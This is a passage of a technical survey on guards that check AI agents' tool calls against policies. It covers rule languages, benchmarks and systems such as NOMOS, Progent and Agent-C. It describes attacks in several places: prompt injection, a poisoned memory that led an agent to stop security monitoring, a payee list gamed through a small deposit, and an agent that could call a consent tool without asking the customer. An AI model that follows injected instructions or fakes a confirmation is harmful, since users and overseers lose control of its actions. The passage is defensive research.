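# Restricted rule languages for guarding AI agents: interpreting model-written rules instead of running model-written code

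## Agents, tool calls and the guards that check them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending an email, moving money, changing a flight booking or running a command on a computer. Organisations usually give the agent a written policy, such as a rule against changing basic-economy bookings, and rely on the model to follow it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how well this works in simulated airline customer service. A mid-sized open model made 353 tool calls that changed the airline's database, and 234 of them (66.3%) broke a clause of the policy. The share falls to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the clause on asking the customer for confirmation.

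A runtime guard is a component outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each proposed action before it runs. Engineers have mostly written the rules for guards by hand, but language models increasingly write them. The designer of a guard then has to decide how much freedom to give the model that writes the rules. A rule could be something close to a filled-in form, or it could be a program.

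### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The user states a task, and the software around the model (the harness) writes a prompt containing the task, the policy and a description of the available functions, which are called tools. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

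Suppose the user writes "please pay the bill in bill-december.txt". The agent first calls a tool that reads the file. The result contains an account number and an amount, and the agent now proposes a payment:

```json
{
  "tool": "send_money",
  "args": {
    "recipient": "GB29NWBK60161331926819",
    "amount": 98.70,
    "subject": "December bill"
  }
}
```

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, write one turn of the loop as three steps. Let τ be the history so far (the task, the actions taken and the results they returned), and let ρ be whatever persists between sessions, such as the agent's memory and its installed skills. At step t:

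```
context   c_t = φ(τ_t, ρ)
output    y_t ~ M(c_t)
action    a_t = ψ(y_t, τ_t, ρ)
```

The function φ selects the context that the model M reads. The tilde marks a random draw, since the same context can produce different outputs. The function ψ either turns the output into an action or rejects it. A defence can work on φ, for example by filtering suspicious text out of the context, or on ψ, by checking the output. A runtime guard is part of ψ. It can examine the payment regardless of what text led the model to propose it, and it can be deterministic even though the model is not.

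### The guard as a checkpoint

In Yu and colleagues' system, the guard is a single function, CHECK(tool, args, facts), which returns either "allow" or "block" together with the rule responsible. The facts describe the situation and come only from tool results and the user's own messages, so model output stating that the user has approved a transfer does not change them. A blocked call produces an error message containing the policy sentence behind the refusal, so that the agent can try a different approach.

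Some guards can also pause a call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new colleague may have the same name. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the rule pauses the transfer until the user confirms it.

The design rests on principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, so every tool call an agent makes must pass through the guard before its function runs. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple enough for people to verify. Least privilege gives each program only the powers its job needs, so an agent that summarises a calendar should not have a payment tool. The same principle applies to the guard's own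 rules, which need only the power to return a verdict.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. A guard's rule fails closed if it blocks a call when a fact it needs is missing, and fails open if it allows the call. The rule's wording can determine which happens. Yu and colleagues point out that a precondition such as "the user has confirmed" blocks the call when the guard has no record of a confirmation, whereas a prohibition such as "no changes if the fare is basic economy" allows the call when the guard has no record of the fare.

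### What a rule consists of

A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a tool call and the state the guard can see, such as "the amount is over 500" or "this account has received money from the user before". A combinator (all, any, not) builds a larger predicate from smaller ones. A rule consists of a predicate, the tools it applies to, and the verdict that applies when the predicate is true. In a restricted rule language, every expression must be built from a fixed set of predicates and combinators that the rule's writer cannot extend.

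Many useful predicates concern provenance, the record of where a value came from, such as the user, a tool result or an untrusted web page. For example, a provenance rule for the payment tool, close to one that Yu and colleagues use for banking, blocks a payment unless the user named the recipient or has paid that recipient before.

```json
{
  "tools": ["send_money"],
  "when": {"not": {"any": [
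    {"named_by_user": "recipient"},
    {"paid_before": "recipient"}
  ]}},
  "verdict": "block"
}
```

The same rule as a line of Python:

```python
block = tool == "send_money" and not (args["recipient"] in user_named or args["recipient"] in paid_before)
```

Both versions block the same payments. A fixed, trusted evaluator interprets the JSON version by reading it as data and looking up each name in the evaluator's own table, and it can only return a verdict. Executing the Python version runs model-written text as a program with whatever powers Python gives it. This line is harmless, but a different line in its place could delete a file.

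### Where models get their rules

A synthesised rule is one that a language model has written, and the model may work from any of three kinds of material.

Rules can come from a policy document. In *NOMOS*, a model reads the policy clause by clause and proposes candidate rules. These then go through a static check, which tests each rule before it takes effect and without running the agent. The check can find, for instance, a rule that reads an argument its tool does not have.

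Another source of rules is the user's task. Progent, a guard that Yu and colleagues ran alongside their own, has a model write a new policy for each request and update it as the work proceeds. The rules fit the task closely, but they cannot be more specific than the request. For example, "Pay the bill, like last month" contains no account number, so a policy derived from it cannot specify the recipient.

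The remaining source is a record of failed runs. Ruan and colleagues give a model batches of eight runs in which an attack succeeded. The model must find the one tool call that caused the harm, identify the harmful part of its arguments, and write a pattern that would have matched it. It may instead report that no tool call caused the harm and write no rule.

### Who attacks, and through what

Ruan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one channel into the agent but cannot alter the model or the harness. They distinguish four cases according to which channel the attacker controls.

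- In direct prompt injection the attacker writes the user's request.
- In indirect prompt injection the request is honest, but the attacker has hidden instructions in content that the agent reads while doing the task, such as a web page, an email or the bill in the example above.
- In memory poisoning the attacker has planted a false fact, a forged authorisation or a malicious standing instruction in the agent's memory during an earlier session.
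- In skill poisoning the agent has a compromised skill or plug-in, which may work as advertised while it carries hidden instructions or code.

In one of their memory cases, an ordinary request triggered the attack. A user asked for a stress test of a new application "according to my standard performance testing procedure". The agent looked up the procedure in its memory, found a planted instruction to pause the security monitoring service first, and issued the commands to stop it.

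How well a rule protects against an attack depends on the channel the attack comes through. The payment rule above allows payments to accounts that the user has named, which helps against a doctored bill but not when the attacker types the request.

### Two benchmarks and three measures

Most of the evidence on such guards comes from two sets of simulated tasks. One of them, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), was built to study indirect injection and has four simulated environments with working tools. Each environment has honest user tasks and attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and each pairing of a task with a goal is one security case. The original release had 629 cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all of the growth is in the workspace environment.

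| Environment | User tasks (2024) | Attacker goals (2024) | Cases (2024) | Cases (v1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Code inspects the state of the environment after each run and decides whether the user, the attacker or both got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

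AgentDojo's main weakness is its standard attack, a generic message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues meant other researchers to add attacks tailored to each defence, yet *SecOPD* still evaluates with the built-in message. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same reliance on templates in all five benchmarks it reviews. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore good evidence that a guard stops the standard attack, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who has studied the guard. AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly simple. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model before tool execution, also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. A guard that distrusts all outside text would presumably block more legitimate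 work there.

The other benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), has no attacker. It tests whether an agent can serve a customer while following a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer. There are 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as toggling airplane mode on a simulated phone. The score depends mainly on whether, at the end, the database holds the right values or the phone has service again. The benchmark family also uses pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k separate runs, which matters to a company that handles the same request many times.

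Scores on τ²-bench call for caution. An agent can complete a task while breaking the policy, so Yu and colleagues counted violations separately. Some tasks also had errors, such as listing the wrong action as the expected one. Sierra, the company behind the series, corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks in *τ³-Bench*, the successor it released in March 2026.

Evaluations often report three measures. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks completed when there is no attack. Utility under attack is how much of the user's legitimate task is completed in attacked runs. If an agent pays the user's bill but also sends money to the attacker, the run can raise both the attack success rate and, as *SecOPD* counts it, utility under attack. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues define utility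 under attack more strictly, excluding runs with harmful side effects. Ruan and colleagues use a language model to judge both attack success and utility under attack, and their utility figure is an average of its scores, so their percentages are not directly comparable with AgentDojo's.

Attack success rate means little without the utility figures, since a guard that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. In the December bill example, the payment rule blocks the payment if an attacker has doctored the file. But the genuine biller's account number also appears only in the file, and Yu and colleagues report that their rule blocks the honest payment too.

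### What form may a synthesised rule take?

The difficulty is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a user might want to open a file to others only on weekdays between nine and four, or only if two people agree, and that a system's standard controls would not cover such wishes. Their general way out was to let users write programs that stand between the data and everyone else. For rules that a model writes, designers have given four answers:

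- an expression in a small fixed language, which an interpreter evaluates;
- a formula in a richer policy language, such as the logic language Datalog, which can also describe how events and data depend on one another;
- ordinary program code, which can compute any check that a programmer could write;
- an instruction to another model, which reads the conversation and judges each call, on the ground that some policies turn on meaning that no formula captures.

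The choice between interpreting model-written rules and running model-written code depends on what interpretation prevents, whether the rules match what the policy's author or the user meant, and which attacks a restricted language's predicates can express.

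## Rules as data: a fixed vocabulary and a small interpreter

A small fixed language with an interpreter is the narrowest of the four answers. The main argument for it is that one person can understand the whole design, including the worst that a careless or malicious rule could do.

### A small language and its evaluator

The language below is an illustration and not the format of any existing system. It has four atomic predicates:

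| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| `{"tool": "send_money"}` | the agent is calling `send_money` |
| `{"over": ["amount", 500]}` | the amount is more than 500 |
| `{"in": ["recipient", "known_payees"]}` | the recipient is on the guard's list of known payees |
| `{"match": ["subject", "*invoice*"]}` | the subject fits the pattern, where `*` stands for any run of characters |

If P and Q are predicates, so are `{"all": [P, Q]}`, `{"any": [P, Q]}` and `{"not": P}`. The `all` and `any` lists can hold more than two predicates. A rule pairs a predicate with a verdict. It needs no separate field for the tools it covers, because the tool's name is a predicate here. The guard keeps the list `known_payees` and fills it with accounts the user has named or paid before. A rule can refer to the list but cannot add to it.

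To begin with, suppose that every rule has the verdict "allow" and that the guard blocks whatever no rule allows. The evaluator is then short:

```
holds(p, call):
    op, x = the single key of p, and its value
    if op is "tool":   return (call.tool = x)
    if op is "all":    return true if holds(q, call) for every q in x, else false
    if op is "any":    return true if holds(q, call) for some q in x, else false
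    if op is "not":    return the opposite of holds(x, call)
    if op is not "over", "in" or "match":   reject the rule
    arg, y = x
    if call.args has no arg:   return false
    v = call.args[arg]
    if op is "over":   return (v > y)
    if op is "in":     return (v is in LISTS[y])
    if op is "match":  return (v fits the pattern y)

check(rules, call):
    if holds(r.when, call) for some r in rules:   return "allow"
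    return "block"
```

Evaluation always ends, which can be proved by induction on the structure of the rule. An atomic predicate needs at most one lookup and one comparison, one search through a finite list, or one match of a finite text against a finite pattern, and all of these end. For a predicate built with a combinator, the evaluator visits each part at most once and combines the answers, so if evaluation ends for each part, it ends for the whole. Every predicate is either atomic or built in this way from finitely many smaller ones, so evaluation ends for all of them. The proof relies on the fact that the language has no loops and a rule cannot refer to itself or to another rule.

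The same induction shows that evaluating a rule made of n predicates and combinators takes at most n calls to `holds`, so the rule's length limits the work of evaluating it. It also shows that evaluating a rule changes nothing outside the evaluator, because every line of the evaluator only reads.

Patterns written in the simple `*` notation are fast to match. Full regular expressions are more expressive, but some widely used matching engines take exponential time on certain patterns. Evaluation would still end in theory, but it might take too long to be practical.

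### One payment rule and three calls

Suppose a user is happy for the agent to pay known payees up to 500 without asking:

```json
{
  "when": {"all": [
    {"tool": "send_money"},
    {"in": ["recipient", "known_payees"]},
    {"not": {"over": ["amount", 500]}}
  ]},
  "verdict": "allow"
}
```

Suppose also that this payment tool pays the full outstanding balance if the amount is missing. The agent proposes three payments to the user's landlord, a known payee.

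| Part of the rule | Amount 98.70 | Amount 900 | No amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool is `send_money` | true | true | true |
| recipient is a known payee | true | true | true |
| amount is over 500 | false | true | false |
| not (amount is over 500) | true | false | true |
| all three conditions | true | false | true |
| Verdict | allow | block | allow |

The result in the last column is wrong. The evaluator found no amount, so it returned false for "over 500", and "not" turned that into true. If the user owes the landlord 5,000, the guard has approved a payment of ten times the limit. A person checking the rule would probably pass it, because the rule reads correctly and the fault is in the line of the evaluator that returns false for a missing argument.

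A missing recipient would not have caused this problem, because "the recipient is a known payee" would have been false and the guard would have blocked the call. In an allow rule, a condition fails closed under zero or two "not"s and fails open under one. In a block rule this is reversed, so "block if the amount is over 500" lets through a call with no amount even though the rule contains no "not". A writer would have to count negations to know what happens when a fact is missing, and a language model is unlikely to do so reliably over hundreds of rules.

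Fail-closed evaluation removes the need to count. The evaluator returns a third value, unknown, when an argument is missing, and the combinators follow the tables of what logicians call Kleene's strong three-valued logic:

- "not" leaves unknown as unknown.
- "all" is false if any part is false. Otherwise it is unknown if any part is unknown, and true if every part is true.
- "any" is true if any part is true. Otherwise it is unknown if any part is unknown, and false if every part is false.

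An allow rule then applies only if its condition is true, and a block rule applies unless its condition is false. For the payment with no amount, "over 500" is now unknown, so "not over 500" and the whole condition are unknown too. The guard blocks the call, and the agent can try again with an amount.

This repair guarantees that if a condition is true or false while some fact is missing, it would have the same value whatever the fact turned out to be. The proof is again by induction. An atomic predicate that needs the missing fact is unknown, so the claim doesn't apply to it, and every other atomic predicate ignores the fact. "Not" only swaps true and false, so its value stays fixed if its part's value does. "All" is true only when every part is true, and false only when some part is false, and by assumption those parts keep their values. The same argument works for "any" with true and false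 exchanged. So the guard never allows a call with a missing amount that it would have blocked had it known the amount.

A guard that blocks a call whenever a condition is unknown will block some calls needlessly. For example, "over 500 or not over 500" is true of every amount, but it evaluates to unknown when the amount is missing. In practice, optional arguments cause more of this needless blocking, because legitimate calls often omit them. One remedy is for the guard to fill in the tool's documented default before evaluating the rule, if that default is a definite value. A default such as "the full balance" qualifies only if the guard can look up the balance.

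Missing arguments have disabled real rules. In the version of NOMOS for AgentDojo, a prohibition's predicate is false if the argument it reads is absent, so the prohibition doesn't apply. One of these predicates, `recipient_unknown`, reads an argument named `recipient`, but the email tool in the travel and workspace environments has an argument named `recipients`. Yu and colleagues report that rules with this mismatch refused nothing in any run. In their customer-service version, the same kind of mismatch would have blocked the tool permanently, which is also wrong but which staff would notice. A prohibition that never applies is harder to notice because it looks the same as one that nobody has tried to break.

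### Named conditions and a store of facts

NOMOS is in one respect narrower than the illustrative language, because its rules have no combinators. A rule is a tuple of five items:

```
r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

id         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type       FORBIDDEN
tools      update_reservation_flights
predicate  cabin_is_basic_economy
clause     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
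```

The predicate must be one of 34 named conditions, which cover three customer-service domains (the AgentDojo version has its own set of six). The tools must exist in the domain. The clause is the policy sentence behind the rule, copied word for word so that an auditor can compare the two.

Much of the logic is inside the named conditions. `payment_limits_violated` covers the rule that a booking may use at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. `cancellation_ineligible` is true if none of four grounds for cancelling applies, one of which is that the booking was made within the last 24 hours. In the illustrative language, a model would have to build such a condition from smaller parts and could misplace a "not". In NOMOS, a person programs the condition once, and the model only has to recognise that a clause requires it.

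The type is either FORBIDDEN or PRECONDITION. A forbidden rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a precondition blocks a call until its predicate is true. The two types differ only when facts are missing, since with complete information a precondition on P is equivalent to a prohibition on "not P". Because of this difference, Yu and colleagues' compiler defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. The model may propose only a condition under which to block, and the compiler derives the type from that condition. This restriction is there because models that wrote rules more freely sometimes reversed the policy and blocked the permitted case.

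A rule's type alone does not determine what happens when a fact is missing, because a predicate's name can contain a negation. One retail rule prohibits the use of most tools while `user_not_authenticated` is true. At the start of a conversation the guard has no information about the customer, so the rule blocks those tools. This prohibition therefore fails closed, while the prohibition on changing basic-economy flights fails open.

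Most of these predicates need information that isn't in the call itself. For example, a call to change a flight contains a reservation number but not the cabin class, so NOMOS looks up the cabin class in a store of facts taken from tool results and the user's messages.

The store also limits each user confirmation to one attempt. Yu and colleagues describe a customer who confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The agent retried the same booking without asking again. The guard blocked the retry, and the agent apologised and transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the strictness because an agent retrying on its own can end up doing something far from what the user approved. That is a fair concern, but this agent was retrying what the customer had approved, and the customer did not get the booking because of a formatting error.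 Keeping the confirmation valid for an identical retry after a failure would avoid this, though it would make the rule slightly more complicated.

A harder problem is that the store treats every structured field it reads as trustworthy. The banking rule permits payments to anyone in the transaction history, so an attacker could become a permitted payee by sending the user a small payment, without writing any instructions. An interpreter can't prevent this, because it would be applying the rule correctly to a fact the attacker supplied. AgentDojo doesn't test for this attack, since its attacks edit the text of existing records and cannot create new ones. Yu and colleagues recommend narrower clauses, such as counting only outgoing payments or asking the user to confirm.

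### A typed form and a fixed compiler

Predicates can also describe task failures that involve no attacker. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, generate rules from agents' failed and successful runs in text-based simulations, including a science laboratory called ScienceWorld. In some ScienceWorld tasks, the agent must focus on the thermometer before focusing on the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the attempt at once.

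The model creates a rule by filling in a form instead of writing code. The form has three parts: a rule type from a menu of six, the parameters, and a message for the agent to read when the rule blocks it.

| Rule type | What it does |
|---|---|
| `ordered_once` | requires one kind of action before another, such as focusing on the thermometer first |
| `no_op_repeat` | blocks an immediate repeat of an action that changed nothing |
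| `idempotence_block` | blocks an option whose effect is already in place, including switching back and forth |
| `revisit_block` | blocks a return to a place the agent has already visited since a key action |
| `generic_deref` | resolves a vague reference such as "the substance" to the one the goal implies |
| `relevance_filter` | limits a kind of action to candidates that appear in the goal |

The parameters come from another fixed menu, whose functions extract particular items from the goal's text. A fixed compiler turns the completed form into a guard, rejecting combinations that make no sense and replacing empty parameters with declared defaults. The result is executable code, but the model has only chosen among templates and values, so the design has the same safety property as an interpreter. The model can only go wrong by choosing an invalid combination or an incorrect parameter.

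The system then replays each new guard over recorded runs. It accepts a guard if it blocks an action in at least 30% of the failed runs, no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs, and no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect in successful and near-successful runs. The replay needs no further model calls because a deterministic guard returns the same result on a recorded action as it would have live.

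Zhao and colleagues compared these guards with written advice based on the same evidence. In ScienceWorld, agents broke the rule in 70% of runs whether or not the prompt contained it, and in none once a guard enforced it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they broke it in 40% of runs with no rule, 39% with the rule in the prompt and 1% with the guard. Zhao and colleagues used the same guard to count the violations, so the task scores are better evidence than these near-zero figures. Over 60 paired ScienceWorld runs, the average score was 44.3 with the advice and 54.6 with the guard, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 1 to 20 points. These results support enforcing rules over only stating them, but they don't show that the restricted form is better than ordinary code, since a correct guard in Python would have blocked the same actions.

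### When rules disagree

A guard with several rules needs a way to combine their verdicts. If one rule allows payments to the landlord and another blocks payments over 500, the two rules conflict on a rent payment of 900.

| Order of the rules | Deny wins | First match wins |
|---|---|---|
| landlord rule, then limit | block | allow |
| limit, then landlord rule | block | block |

If deny wins, a call goes through only if no block rule applies to it. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a new block rule can only reduce what the agent may do. This suits model-written rules, since a mistaken block rule can block legitimate calls but cannot allow a call that another rule blocks. The drawback is that exceptions have to be written into the block rule itself ("over 500 and not to the landlord").

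If the first matching rule applies, as in many network firewalls, exceptions are easy to write because they go above the rule they modify. But the effect of a rule then depends on its position, so a model can produce the wrong policy by adding a correct rule in the wrong place.

NOMOS and MetaAct both let any one rule block a call, so the blocks add up as rules are combined. When Zhao and colleagues combined about 33 rules that had each passed the replay test, the share of actions blocked rose from 35% under a task's own rules to 45%, and to 51% where the rules covered overlapping actions. In the overlapping condition, the guard blocked more than half of the agent's actions in over a third of the runs. Every combination compiled without error, so a check of the rules' form would not have found the problem.

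Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use both methods. A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions and specifies a fallback for when it blocks a call. In Progent's notation, a rule for the December bill might be:

```
allow send_money
  when { recipient == "GB29NWBK60161331926819" and amount <= 500 }
  fallback return "Pay only the account on the bill, up to 500."
```

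The conditions can compare values, look for an item in a list, check the length of an array or match a regular expression, and they can use "and", "or" and "not". The fallback can end the run, ask the user or return a message to the agent. Shi and colleagues implement the conditions in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing what JSON data may contain. Models have seen a lot of JSON in training and can write it without further training. Missing values need attention here too, because a schema that limits a property also accepts an object without it, unless the schema lists the property as required.

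Within a single policy, forbid rules come before allow rules, and a call that matches neither is blocked by default:

```
P allows c   if and only if   no forbid rule in P matches c
                              and some allow rule in P matches c
```

Because the conditions are so limited, an automated solver can check whether one policy allows any call that another does not. No solver can do this for every pair of Python functions. Progent runs this check when a model revises the policy during a task. For instance, once the agent has looked up the right account, the model may narrow "any recipient" to that account, and the change takes effect at once. A change that would allow any new call needs approval, so the set of allowed calls cannot grow without it. This protection depends on the approver's judgment. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues approve every widening automatically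 to simulate a careless user, so the check does not block any changes.

### What a general policy can put out of reach

Progent also layers its policies. People write a fixed general policy G, and a model writes a policy T for the task at hand. The guard checks each call against G first. If a rule in G matches, the guard applies that rule and ignores T. Otherwise, it applies T.

| General policy G | Task policy T | Result |
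|---|---|---|
| forbids the call | any | block |
| allows the call | any | allow |
| has no matching rule | allows the call | allow |
| has no matching rule | forbids it or has no matching rule | block |

Write A(P) for the calls that a policy P allows, F(G) for the calls that a rule in G forbids, and A(G, T) for the calls that the two layers allow together. From the table,

```
A(G, T) = A(G) ∪ (A(T) \ F(G))
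```

where the backslash means "except those in". A forbidden call is not in A(G), because G's forbid rules come before its allow rules, and it is not in the second part, which leaves out F(G) by definition. So no task policy can regain a call that the general policy forbids. This remains true if an attacker has taken over the model that writes T. An organisation that forbids deleting the customer database can rely on that whatever the task policy contains.

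Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that A(G, T) ⊆ A(G), meaning that the two layers together never allow a call that the general policy alone would block. This does not follow from their algorithm. Suppose G allows the tools that read files and has no rule about payments. On its own, G blocks every payment by default. If a task policy T allows a payment to the biller, the two layers together allow that payment, so it is in A(G, T) but not in A(G).

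Their own AgentDojo experiment has this structure. Its general policy allows common read-only tools and deliberately forbids nothing, leaving every decision about sensitive tools to the task policy. F(G) is therefore empty and the confinement result protects nothing, so any security the experiment shows comes from the rules the model wrote.

The stronger claim would hold if both layers had to approve a call, since A(G) ∩ A(T) is always a subset of A(G). But the general policy would then have to allow in advance every payment that any task might require, which is the problem task policies are meant to solve. Most organisations would probably do better to keep Progent's design and write out their prohibitions in full, since the task policy can allow anything they leave out.

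In the table, an allow rule in the general policy is also final, so if an organisation allows web browsing outright, no task policy can limit the agent to one site. With more than two layers (an organisation's, a developer's, a user's and the task's, for example), the highest layer with a matching rule decides, and within that layer, deny rules override allow rules. People writing the upper layers should therefore use allow rules sparingly. The implementation also has to distinguish "forbidden" from "no rule matched". Progent's published algorithm does so by checking whether the result is the default fallback, so if a forbid rule returned the same fallback, the call would pass down to the next layer.

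### The price of a fixed vocabulary

Rules in a restricted language can refer only to what its vocabulary describes. Yu and colleagues ran into this limit when they moved from banking to Slack. Their four predicates for banking could not express that a message contained a link the user had never mentioned, or that the agent was about to open such a link. The Slack rules let 18.1% of attacks through until a person added two more predicates.

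Some policy clauses cannot be written as predicates. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and then obtain a "yes". Yu and colleagues' hand-written compliance checker tests only for the "yes", because they found no mechanical way to test whether the agent had listed the details. A guard that has access only to tool calls also cannot enforce policies about what an agent may say to a customer.

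Adding predicates helps less than one might expect. In an earlier version of MetaAct with five rule types, seven of ten rejected rules were attempts to describe an agent wandering away from the place where it had to work, which none of the five types could express. Zhao and colleagues added `revisit_block` for this purpose. In three runs before the addition, 8, 9 and 10 of the 16 task types had an accepted rule, and in three runs after it, 8, 9 and 9 did. Of the rejected rules, 71% failed because they blocked nothing in the failed runs. The model could describe what had gone wrong but could not write a rule that applied to it. These are small numbers from one simulation, but they suggest that the vocabulary is not always what limits a restricted language.

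Each new predicate also adds code that has to be trusted. The interpreter ensures that a rule can only return a verdict, but not that a predicate computes what its name suggests. In NOMOS, the test for whether the user named a file looks for the file's identifier in the user's messages. When a user wrote a numbered list, the test therefore counted the files with identifiers 1 and 2 as named, and the guard let an agent delete them on an attacker's instructions. Yu and colleagues publish every rule they enforced but not the code behind the predicates, so outsiders can read the rules but can't check what they do. One person can understand the whole design only if they can also read the predicates' code.

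The illustrative language also has no way to refer to earlier calls, so it cannot express "send no email after reading a confidential file". MetaAct's `ordered_once` handles one pattern of this kind, and NOMOS's confirmations handle another, but a person had to foresee each pattern and build it in.

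## Richer policy languages: order, memory and the flow of data

Suppose a company lets an agent read files and send email, but forbids it from emailing anyone outside the company once it has read a confidential file.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| First call | `read_file("/public/prices.txt")` | `read_file("/confidential/merger.txt")` |
| Second call | `send_email("sam@supplier.net", "Please call me today.")` | `send_email("sam@supplier.net", "Please call me today.")` |

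The policy allows the email in run A and forbids it in run B. A rule based only on the current call's tool name and arguments must return the same verdict for both, because these are identical in the two runs. It will therefore either block the legitimate email or allow the forbidden one. Adding predicates about the recipient or the text would not help, because both are the same in the two emails.

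A guard needs only one bit of memory to track whether an agent has read a confidential file. A programmer could have the guard set a flag when the agent reads one, and add a predicate that tests the flag. But organisations have many policies about the order of actions, and each would need its own flag. For example, an agent should authenticate a customer before it shows an order, and a coding agent should scan its latest edits before it publishes them. The best argument for a richer language is that a person or model writing the rules can state a new pattern without changing the guard.

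### Triggers and interventions in AgentSpec

AgentSpec, which Wang and colleagues use to pause a transfer to the wrong Bob, also lets rule writers choose when a rule applies and what happens next. A rule has a trigger, a list of predicates and one or more enforcements. The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. If all the predicates hold, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, make the model reconsider or carry out a preset action. Preset actions matter when blocking is not enough, such as when a self-driving car is too close to the vehicle in front and has to increase its distance.

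The company's email policy might look like this:

```
rule @no_outside_email
trigger send_email
check
    !is_internal_recipient
    has_read_confidential
enforce
    stop
end
```

AgentSpec's rule language has "not" and an implied "and", but it cannot express "earlier". To check earlier steps, the rule relies on `has_read_confidential`, a Python function that receives the user's request and a record of the run so far. A person or a model writes that function, and the guard executes it. AgentSpec can enforce the policy only because Python can search the record. An auditor who reads the rule sees a descriptive function name and has to read the Python code to learn what it tests.

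Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three domains. Under the rules, a car complied in every run of driving scenarios where it had previously broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey. A simulated household robot carried out no dangerous instructions under the rules, compared with up to 79% without them, depending on the type of hazard. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

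The results for code are less clear. Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs. By their counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent turned out not to have written the flaw in question. Coverage was also uneven. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category for side-channel vulnerabilities (leaks through timing, for example). Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the results show that AgentSpec can express rules against known dangers but are weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has described.

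### Order as part of the language: Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, put order into the language itself. Their system, Agent-C, has five constructs for describing a whole run:

- `Forall` requires every call to a tool to meet a condition.
- `Exists` requires at least one such call.
- `Before` requires an earlier call, such as authentication before access to an order.
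- `After` requires a later call, such as closing a file after opening it.
- `Seq` requires two calls to occur in a given order.

The email policy is the negation of a `Seq`:

```
not Seq( read_file(path = p),  confidential(p),
         send_email(to = r),   external(r) )
```

Here `confidential(p)` and `external(r)` are shorthand for tests on the text of the path and the address. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists":

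```
There are no times t < u such that
    call t is read_file(p)   and confidential(p), and
    call u is send_email(r)  and external(r).
```

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and uses an automated solver, Z3, to check whether any continuation of that record would satisfy the rules. In run B, the times t = 1 and u = 2 already break the rule and no later call can undo the violation, so Agent-C rejects the email. In run A, the solver easily finds a continuation, since the run could end there. If the solver returns no answer within its two-minute limit, Agent-C fails closed by discarding the call.

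The question about continuations is needed for rules like "close every file you open". An agent that has just opened a file has not yet obeyed the rule, but it still can. Agent-C therefore allows the opening and checks again when the agent tries to finish. If the file is still open, Agent-C can end the run with an error, but it cannot make the model close the file.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C also intervenes earlier than most guards, while the model is generating the tool call. If a completed call breaks a rule, Agent-C backtracks to the tool's name and lets the model choose again from there. Providers of closed models do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the start. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on one small open model, Qwen3-8B, in simulated retail service. The model completed 42.1% of tasks with backtracking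 and 36.5% with reprompting, which used about two-thirds more output tokens.

The main tests used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. With Agent-C, no agent broke the policy in any run. The method guarantees this if the rules are right, so the share of tasks that agents completed without a violation is more informative.

| Model and domain | No guard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
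| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | not tested | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | not tested | 43.5% |

The weaker model gained far more than the stronger one. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, so the richer language was not always an advantage.

The guarantee also depends on what enters the record. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record a customer's consent. A model could presumably satisfy the formula by calling this tool without asking the customer. NOMOS avoids this by taking confirmations from the customer's own messages.

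### Permitted sequences and remembered values: Sapien

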